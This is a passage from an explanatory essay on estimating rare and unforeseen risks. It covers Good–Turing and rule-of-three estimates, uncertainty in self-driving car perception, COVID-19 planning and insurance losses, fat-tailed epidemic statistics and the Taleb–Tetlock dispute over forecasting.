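Taleb also says the method needs no prior information, unlike Bayesian methods, in which the choice of prior matters however long the record is. He is right about the priors. With no events in *n* trials, a prior that treats every value of *p* as equally likely gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2), and another common prior gives 0.5/(*n* + 1), so the first estimate is still about twice the second after a billion trials. But the median estimate under the first prior is about 0.69/*n*, which is also what Taleb's method gives. Choosing one half in his method therefore affects the estimate much as choosing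 a prior does.

A statistician who commented on the 2021 post doubted that data with no events could give a best estimate, and thought that reasonable bounds might be all anyone could offer. Taleb replied that one could let *q* range from 1/4 to 3/4. With no events, that gives a band from about 0.29/*n* to 1.39/*n*, whose upper end is less than half the rule-of-three bound.

### How often something new turns up

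Neither formula estimates how likely it is that the next event will be of a kind nobody has recorded. For this, testers can use a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of all unseen kinds is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 120 of them are of kinds that appear only once, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about

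120 ÷ 10,000 = 1.2%.

The reason is that 120 of the 10,000 events in the log are each the only one of their kind. Any one of them would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. This share gives the tester a measured probability for a catch-all category covering kinds of event not yet seen.

The estimate assumes that events are independent draws from a mix that does not change, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) sets out. Moving a fleet to a snowier city breaks this assumption. The result also depends on how testers define a "kind". Few kinds will appear only once if testers log every closure as "roadworks", but almost every closure will be new if they record the exact position of each cone.

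The table applies all three methods to a log of 10,000 events.

| Method | What it estimates | Observation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Upper bound on the chance of one chosen kind | None in 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Maximum ignorance | Central estimate of the chance of one chosen kind | None in 10,000 | 0.007% |
| Good–Turing | Total chance of all unseen kinds | 120 kinds seen once | 1.2% |

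These results are compatible. For example, 400 unseen kinds with a 0.003% chance each would add up to 1.2%.

All three methods estimate how often something happens, not how much harm it does. Suppose the fleet logs 10,000 unusual events per million miles. At the Good–Turing estimate of 1.2%, about 12,000 of the events in 100 million miles will be of new kinds. If one in 100,000 of these kills somebody, they cause 0.12 deaths per 100 million miles, about a ninth of the human rate. If one in 1,000 does, they cause 12 deaths, eleven times the human rate. The Good–Turing estimate is the same in both cases. A tester can apply the rule of three to fatal crashes alone, but the bound will be the same whether a crash kills one person or many.

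### When several networks make the same mistake

A self-driving car could handle an unfamiliar object more safely if its software detected that the object was unfamiliar and then slowed the car or called for help. These cars recognise objects with neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and give each label on a list a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Those probabilities are a poor guide to whether the training examples included anything similar to the object.

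One common remedy is a deep ensemble. Developers train several networks separately, usually from different random starting points, and compare their answers. They can measure total uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged answer. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual answers leaves the uncertainty due to disagreement between the networks, which developers treat as epistemic. The table shows this for four hypothetical networks choosing between "pedestrian" and "road sign". Entropy is in bits, so an even split between two labels has an entropy of 1.

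| Image | Probability of "pedestrian" from each network | Total uncertainty | Due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar but blurred shape | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| An unfamiliar object on which the networks differ | 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A pedestrian whom all four networks label a sign | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.08 | 0 |

The last row is the dangerous one because the ensemble gives no warning. This can happen because the networks usually share the same training data and list of labels, and giving them different starting points does not supply missing examples. Koopman's team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Four networks trained on those data could easily have shared the fault. Disagreement between networks, like any uncertainty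 computed inside a model, covers only the differences that the developers have allowed for.

Recent results show that such methods help but are far from reliable. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, tested networks on photographs chosen to fool them. A conventional network mislabeled a pelican with 87% confidence and a pug with 95%. A network designed to represent epistemic uncertainty also mislabeled both, but with only 4% and 33% confidence, so a confidence threshold could have caught both errors. These two pictures were chosen as illustrations, so they are weak evidence on their own.

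Manchingal and colleagues also compared how well methods separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a random familiar one. The scores ranged from roughly 80% to 98%. They favour methods that use sets or ranges of probabilities, and these did better than deep ensembles. Even with a score of 95%, a method ranks one such pair in 20 in the wrong order, and a busy street is much harder than a small picture of a single object. Ensembles also become slower and need more computation with each network added, which matters in a car that has to react at once.

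Road experience in 2026 is consistent with these limits. According to the June recall, cars entered construction zones "at speed", which one would not expect of software that had detected its own uncertainty. This evidence is indirect, though, since the cars may have done so partly because the software was prioritizing other hazards.

Another approach looks for failures before the cars encounter them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (2026) uses AI agents to write scenarios with features such as clutter or narrow passages, and runs them in a simulator. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit, the framework flags an area 3 scenario. This is an easy way to find dangerous combinations of familiar things, but it is less likely to find something that neither the agents nor the simulator can represent.

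### Can mileage exhaust the surprises?

Koopman has argued since *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough. His reason is that rare situations form a long tail, in which each kind is very unlikely but there are so many kinds that their combined risk is large. (This is a different problem from the fat-tailed losses of August 2007, where a single event could be enormous.)

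Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. If there are only ten kinds, each occurring once in 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 100 million miles will almost certainly meet them all, and its engineers can fix them. But if there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the same fleet will meet about 100 of them, and fixing every one would reduce the danger by only 0.1%. The Good–Turing estimate can help tell these cases apart, because in the second case nearly every surprise in the log would be of a kind seen only once.

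Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* adds that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then go, even if somebody is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it round. Koopman also warns that retraining may not work, citing a report that a school district's attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses failed.

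Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and says that any mistake not caused by faulty equipment is by definition an edge case. This definition makes it too easy to blame every failure on the long tail of rare situations. Freeway closures are common, and Waymo's engineers knew about the problem for months before it recurred. The Waymo case supports Koopman's warning about retraining more than his claim that there are too many rare situations to find.

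Developers can reply that they don't have to list the surprises, because a crash record includes the effects of all of them. Waymo says that its cars, when driving without a human driver, have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers. Jonathan Slotkin compared the results from roughly 100 million of these driverless miles to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) disputes this reading.

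For injuries, the developers have the better argument. If human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over some distance and the automated cars had one, the chance of doing that well by luck would be less than 1 in 10 million. The comparison could still be unfair if the human drivers used more dangerous roads or older cars, but those differences would have to be very large to explain a 95% reduction.

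A record of 100 million miles is too short to judge the risk of deaths, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 34% chance of covering that distance without a fatality. The record is even weaker evidence about events that could affect many cars at once, such as a faulty update or an earthquake, since a fleet may drive for years before encountering one. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls a net reduction in harm only the starting point for what the public should accept. California's regulator evidently agreed that a good average was not enough, since it acted on the freeway incursions even though Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the 5 November incident.

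As a general precaution against unlisted situations, companies already let the car contact a human assistant. Koopman thinks robotaxis will need such assistants for a long time. This works only if the software detects that it needs help, which an overconfident network may not do. The assistant must then understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve it, and make few mistakes. Koopman also wants companies to plan for enough staff to cope when a power cut or a hurricane leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once.

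## COVID-19 and the dispute over forecasting rare events

COVID-19's arrival was a known unknown for the UK government and life insurers, which had planned for a pandemic. But some of its effects, such as a rise in claims for cyberattacks, were missing from the models of the companies that had to pay those claims. Taleb called COVID-19 a white swan, meaning a predictable event. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) called it "only grayish, closer to White than Black". Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, is known for running forecasting tournaments, and Taleb has long disputed what they can show about rare disasters.

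The right label depends on the question.

| Question in 2019 | Who faced it | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a pandemic? | UK planners and life insurers | Its date and size, a known unknown |
| What if it isn't influenza? | UK planners | A plan, although coronaviruses were familiar |
| Will it increase cyber claims? | Cyber insurers | The question itself, an unknown unknown |
| Do our policies exclude it? | Business-interruption insurers | A correct answer, because many wrongly believed that they did |

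### A plan for the wrong disease

The first report of Baroness Hallett's UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Module 1* (2024), compares the worst-case scenarios in official risk assessments from 2014, 2016 and 2019. The government had therefore considered a pandemic repeatedly, but the Inquiry concluded that ministers, officials and scientists had prepared for the "wrong pandemic". The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that their plans covered only influenza, not other pathogens such as coronaviruses. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, said she regretted the reliance on an influenza plan.

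A coronavirus outbreak was easy to imagine because there had already been two. Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) lists between 774 and 916 deaths from SARS and 858 from MERS. If the planners thought about a coronavirus pandemic and dismissed it, they made the same mistake as a roulette player who wrongly rules out the double zero. If it never occurred to them, specialists could have told them about it.

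### What insurers had priced

Insurers charge for the catastrophes they expect, so their results give some idea of which ones they had allowed for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews their record on cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, concludes that insurers price known unknowns competently but fail badly with unknown unknowns.

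The main measure is the loss ratio, the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it earns. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% suggests they charged too much.

Life insurers coped with COVID-19 fairly well. They already used data from past epidemics to plan for years with many extra deaths, and solvency rules required them to take pandemics into account when setting aside capital. Cyber insurers had coped with large attacks too. In 2017, WannaCry cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet the industry's loss ratio was 32.4%, lower than in previous years. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers quickly raised their premiums.

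Trout attributes this rise to the pandemic. Criminals exploited people's fear and their dependence on official advice, which was easy to fake, and the sudden move to working from home left gaps in companies' security. Loss ratios later returned to their earlier level, which supports this explanation, but the timing alone is not enough to determine how many of the attacks would have happened anyway.

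Business-interruption insurers, who compensate companies that cannot trade, also suffered heavy losses. They had not foreseen long lockdowns and the resulting supply shortages. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them. Trout treats these losses as an unknown unknown, which is only partly right. Insurers who believed their policies excluded pandemics had thought about pandemics. The lockdowns may have been an unknown unknown, but these insurers were also wrong about their own policies, which a lawyer could have checked.

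Trout's evidence that insurers price competently is also weaker than it looks. A loss ratio of 32.4% is below 40%, the level at which Trout suspects overcharging. Cyber policies limit or exclude many catastrophic losses, so insurers may have done well partly because they took on little of that risk.

The nuclear evidence is mixed as well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the Reactor Safety Study had put core damage at once in 20,000. Trout cites later research that found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the longer American record shows one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. At that rate, the insurers' estimate was almost ten times too high and the official one about five times too low. Premiums also have to cover expenses and profit, so they may overstate the risk that insurers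 expected.

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Insurers already knew about terrorism, since earlier attacks had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, but they had overlooked how large an attack could be. The size of epidemics is just as hard to judge from experience.

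### How large can an epidemic be?

Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, for which they used the death toll as of April 2020. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million. By their central estimates, the Black Death caused 39% of all the deaths, and adding the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu brings the share to nearly three-quarters.

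If epidemic death tolls had a finite average, the largest toll should become a negligible share of the total as data accumulate, but in this record it doesn't. Cirillo and Taleb therefore used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the shape of a distribution's tail from its largest observations. They fitted a curve to the epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, about a third of the list. Their tail parameter, ξ, was 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of 1/1.62, or about 0.62. Doubling the death toll therefore divides the probability of an epidemic at least that large by only about 1.5, compared with 8 in the earlier example of bank losses.

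A power law with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite average, which is impossible for deaths, because an epidemic can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb solve this by stretching the scale before fitting the curve. If *L* is the smallest toll considered and *H* is the world population of 7.7 billion, they replace each toll *y* with

*z* = *L* − *H* ln[(*H* − *y*)/(*H* − *L*)].

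This hardly changes ordinary values. A toll of 10 million becomes about 10.006 million, but a toll equal to the whole population becomes infinite. They fit the tail on the stretched scale and then convert it back. The average for epidemics above the threshold is then 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the data. For the whole list it is 7 million instead of 4.9 million. A simple average is too low because the record probably doesn't include the worst epidemic that could happen.

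Historical death tolls are unreliable, so Cirillo and Taleb repeated the analysis on 10,000 copies of the data in which each toll could vary by up to 20%. They also tried 10,000 versions with one to seven epidemics removed. The parameter stayed above 1. But these checks don't remove the uncertainty from having so few large epidemics. The estimate of 1.62 is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, so the evidence for an infinite average on the stretched scale is not strong. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data might show that the average is finite, but argue that the variance would still be infinite and sample averages would remain unreliable.

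Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits the same data. Beyond some size, death tolls are much rarer under a log-normal than under a power law, and the log-normal's average is finite. When Corral simulated 72 epidemics from a log-normal, they produced the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law. A power law described the 21 largest epidemics adequately, but the log-normal fit significantly better once smaller ones were included. The power-law exponent also rose as Corral raised the cut-off, as expected if the true curve were log-normal.

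Corral's objection is statistically sound, but it gives planners little reassurance. Under his fitted log-normal, with the toll capped at 7.7 billion, the average epidemic kills about 14 million people, twice Cirillo and Taleb's figure. Both curves suggest that the historical average is too low, and they differ mainly at extremes that nobody has observed.

### Had forecasting failed?

In June 2020, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that epidemic models had misled governments. A model for the US state of Georgia predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of reopening, but 896 people died. New York's governor warned that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive-care beds. On 10 April 2020, according to press reports quoted in the paper, 18,569 people were in hospital with the virus and 4,908 were in intensive care.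 Meanwhile, fear of overcrowding kept heart patients away from hospitals and delayed cancer treatment.

Some of the examples are weaker. For Tennessee, the article lists an early forecast of 15,500 hospital beds beside a figure of 1,232 under the heading "What happened", but the second figure is a revised forecast. A longer version of the article reports New York's 140,000 hospital beds as intensive-care beds, which greatly exaggerates the forecasting error.

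Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) replied in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that the forecasters and their critics were both wrong. If the distribution of deaths has no finite mean, the sample average does not converge as data accumulate, so a single figure describes the danger badly even if it turns out to be correct. Taleb and colleagues wanted policy to depend on the shape of the distribution's tail instead.

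They also pointed out how fast small errors grow. Suppose 100 people are infected and the number grows at a continuous daily rate *r*, so that after 60 days it is 100*e*^(60*r*). That is about 40,000 people at 10% a day, 810,000 at 15% and 16.3 million at 20%. If 10% and 20% are equally likely, the average outcome is 8.2 million, ten times the forecast at 15%. Taleb notes in the 2020 book that an epidemic's growth rate can be thin-tailed even though its death toll is not. A forecaster can therefore estimate the rate well and still be far off on the toll.

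A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. If a governor closes schools because of a frightening forecast and fewer people die than it predicted, the forecast will look like a failure. Taleb and colleagues treat some forecasts as warnings of what will happen if nobody acts. Ioannidis and colleagues feared that modellers would use this argument to excuse bad forecasts, by crediting lockdowns with the whole difference between their predictions and the outcome. Both points are reasonable, and a modeller can reduce the problem by stating in advance which policies a forecast assumes.

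Ioannidis and colleagues called the attack on single-figure forecasts a "strawman", arguing that serious modellers publish a range of outcomes. Gelman (2020), a statistician, thought Taleb had the better argument, writing in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard." He also recalled that in April 2020 Ioannidis had estimated fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season. The number passed 100,000 in May. Ioannidis and colleagues later acknowledged that some of Ioannidis's own forecasts had failed.

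Forecasts that give a range can be tested fairly even when the quantity has a fat tail. If a forecaster gives many 95% ranges, about 95% of the outcomes should fall inside them. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* applies this test to about 9.7 million forecasts by 24 teams, made one to four weeks ahead. The 95% ranges were least reliable during the growth phases of three waves, when hospitals most needed them, and contained fewer than half of the outcomes. Another comparison, *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, found that about two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. Ioannidis and colleagues were therefore largely right that forecasting had failed.

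The two sides were closer on policy than their tone suggests. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted an immediate lockdown while tens of millions of deaths seemed possible. Taleb and colleagues preferred border checks, masks and limits on large gatherings, and regarded lockdowns as a consequence of acting too late. They disagreed about how to respond as evidence arrived. Taleb and colleagues argued that learning about the disease does not make the tail of the distribution thinner. Ioannidis and colleagues wanted to drop extreme forecasts once better data made them implausible, and compared a long lockdown to fire insurance that costs more than the house.

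Ioannidis and colleagues have the stronger case on this point. If good data show that a virus kills at most 1% of the people it infects, then infecting all 7.7 billion people in the world once would kill at most 77 million. That would be terrible, but the limit rules out many of the higher death tolls that history alone would allow. Taleb and colleagues are right that the virus could mutate, so planners should still allow for a worse outcome. Their case for acting quickly is much stronger early in an epidemic, when nobody knows the fatality rate.

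### How a good forecaster can go bankrupt

Tetlock's tournaments ask questions such as whether a particular government will fall by a certain date. Contestants answer with a probability, and the organisers usually mark them with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability *q*, and *x* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(*q* − *x*)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

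Nobody knows the true probability of a government falling, but the score can still rank forecasters. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first part is due to chance, and even somebody who knew *p* would expect to score that much. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls this person the "savant". The second part is the penalty for choosing the wrong probability. When two people answer the same questions, the first part is the same for both, so the difference between their average scores reflects their skill once there are enough questions to even out the luck. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) makes the same point and observes that few people seem to know it.

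Forecasters are "calibrated" if the events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Calibration is useful, but it says nothing about how large the events are. Suppose an insurer estimates a 10% chance each year of an epidemic that kills more than 1,000 people in its country. Over 20 years there are two such epidemics, exactly as forecast. The insurer's average Brier score is

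(18 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) ÷ 20 = 0.09,

which is the best possible score for anyone who gives the same probability every year.

The insurer pays $1,000 for each death. It assumes that a typical epidemic will kill 5,000 people, so it expects to pay $500,000 a year and charges $1 million. The first epidemic kills 2,000 people and costs $2 million. The second kills 200,000 and costs $200 million. The insurer has collected $20 million in premiums and owes $202 million. If the second epidemic had also killed 2,000 people, the insurer would have made a $16 million profit with the same Brier score.

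Taleb and Tetlock (2013) drew this distinction together in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*. They called yes-or-no outcomes "binary" and outcomes of varying size "vanilla", a term from options trading. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* reprints their example of the First World War. A few observers saw that the great powers of Europe might go to war, but virtually nobody expected the war to kill 20 million people.

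If losses follow a power law with an exponent α greater than 1, those above a high threshold average α/(α − 1) times the threshold. With an exponent of 1.1, they average 11 times the threshold, and with an exponent of 1 or less, the average is infinite. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, compares a yes-or-no bet on a disaster to health insurance that pays the same sum to anyone who is "very ill". The sum will be far too small for some patients.

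The chance of a disaster and the expected loss can move in opposite directions. A 10% chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $1 million. If the chance falls to 5% but the loss rises to $40 million, the expected loss doubles. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) use cases like this to argue that skill at forecasting whether something happens provides no information about the damage.

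That claim is too strong, because a forecaster can answer a series of yes-or-no questions about whether an epidemic will kill more than 1,000 people, more than 2,000, and so on. Taleb objects that it would take infinitely many such bets to reproduce an open-ended loss, but the world's population limits the number of deaths. If each threshold is double the last, about 23 questions cover the range from 1,000 to 7.7 billion deaths, and the answers would place the toll within a factor of two. The main difficulty is checking whether the answers about the highest thresholds are accurate.

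### Can a tournament test very small probabilities?

Tetlock's best-known results come from forecasting tournaments sponsored in the 2010s by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. Over four years and more than 400 questions, his programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included the official control group and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, although Friedman thinks the problem is correctable.

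The IARPA organisers chose questions that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of a "yes". This is sensible for finding good forecasters but leaves out the rare events that Taleb cares about. Suppose many events each have a true probability of 1%. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

This difference would equal two standard deviations of luck after about 2,000 independent questions. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and the second forecaster says 1 in 100,000, it would take about 200,000 questions. A logarithmic score gives a much larger penalty for assigning a tiny probability to an event that happens, but the organisers still have to wait for such an event.

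Tetlock and colleagues accept most of this. They expect the benefits of their training to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but say nobody knows how quickly. To find out more, Tetlock's group ran a tournament on existential risks, and Tetlock (2025) lists a journal article with the initial results. Even a long-running tournament can't show who is right about dangers that may not occur for centuries.

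### Rivals or complements?

Tetlock and colleagues argue that better probabilities and preparation for disasters complement each other. Forecasters separate real threats from false alarms, while policymakers decide how many false alarms to tolerate. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical curves based roughly on tournament results. To catch half of the real threats, an ordinary forecaster would raise a false alarm in 31% of cases with no threat. A superforecaster, one of the most accurate contestants, would do so in 16%.

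Their figures also show that better forecasting helps much less when the aim is to miss almost nothing. To catch 99% of real threats, the ordinary forecaster would have to accept a false-alarm rate of 96%, and the superforecaster 90%. Taleb recommends roughly this policy for pandemics, which helps explain why he is unimpressed by the tournaments.

But the policy depends on judgements of probability. Taleb and colleagues limit their precautionary rule to dangers that multiply and could affect a whole system, and they admit that some alleged risks are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone can identify the frivolous ones without judging how likely they are. Without such judgements, anybody with a frightening story could stop genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. Ioannidis and colleagues had raised much the same issue when they asked whether to prepare for an event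 with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and at what cost.

Tetlock and colleagues also ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. If preparations cost $50 billion and would save $1 trillion in a pandemic, the expected saving rises from $10 billion to $100 billion, which makes the preparations worthwhile. Taleb, Richman and colleagues chose a less favourable example, asking whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. It usually wouldn't, because a better estimate is useful only if it moves the probability past the point at which somebody would act.

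Taleb's side can reasonably object that the $1 trillion in the president's calculation is very uncertain. Comparing costs with benefits would make no sense if the expected loss were infinite, but Cirillo and Taleb showed how to obtain a finite average by recognising that the world's population is limited. The president could use their method to get a rough figure, which would justify preparing at a lower probability than the historical average does.

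The two sides disagree about what their joint 2013 paper meant. Tetlock and colleagues say it recognised that the approaches were complementary. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb and colleagues say it meant "the exact opposite", and that this was why Taleb refused to take part in the IARPA project. The 2013 paper's abstract warns that using yes-or-no bets to protect against losses of varying size can be disastrous. That is closer to Taleb's reading, though people could still use each method for its own purpose.

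Tetlock's general argument is stronger than Taleb's. The insurer in the example needs both the probability of an epidemic and an estimate of how bad it could be, and it went bankrupt because it had only the probability. But Taleb is right that a good Brier score is not evidence that a forecaster can estimate how bad an epidemic could be.

### Questions that nobody asked

A forecasting tournament can score only the questions on its list. In 2019 its organisers could have asked whether a pandemic would kill more than a million people by the end of 2021. But to ask whether a pandemic would increase cyber insurance claims, someone would first have had to connect the disease with home working and weak security. Without that question, forecasters' scores would not have reflected whether they had made the connection.

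Extreme value theory has the same gap. Cirillo and Taleb chose to study deaths, and a list of death tolls since 429 BC contains no information about home working, so a cyber insurer could have fully accepted their estimate and still charged the wrong premium.

Taleb's advice is more useful here than his statistics, because containing an outbreak early reduces the need for lockdowns and so prevents many of their effects, including those nobody has thought of. Tetlock's approach can also help, since a more accurate early warning gives people more time to notice such effects. Both depend on somebody recognising the outbreak as a threat.

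The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the civil service regularly bring in "red teams", outsiders who challenge its evidence, policies and advice, to find possibilities missing from official plans. Trout similarly suggests programmes devoted solely to identifying new threats. An insurer could start with a danger that one department already models. The life-insurance department has a pandemic scenario, so the company could ask the cyber and business-interruption departments what that scenario would do to their customers. This takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to imagine a new kind of disaster.

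It is hard to tell how much such an exercise has missed, but comparing two independent teams gives a rough idea. Suppose one team lists 40 possible effects of a pandemic and another lists 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found the same share of all the effects there are to find, the total is

30 ÷ 0.3 = 100.

Together the teams have listed 58, so about 42 are still missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch.

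The estimate's accuracy depends on how independent the teams are. Two groups of epidemiologists will probably think of the same medical effects and overlook the same clauses in insurance contracts, so their lists will overlap too much and the calculation will underestimate how much is missing. If the second team includes a lawyer and a network engineer, the lists should overlap less, and the planner will get a longer list and a more realistic estimate of what it omits.
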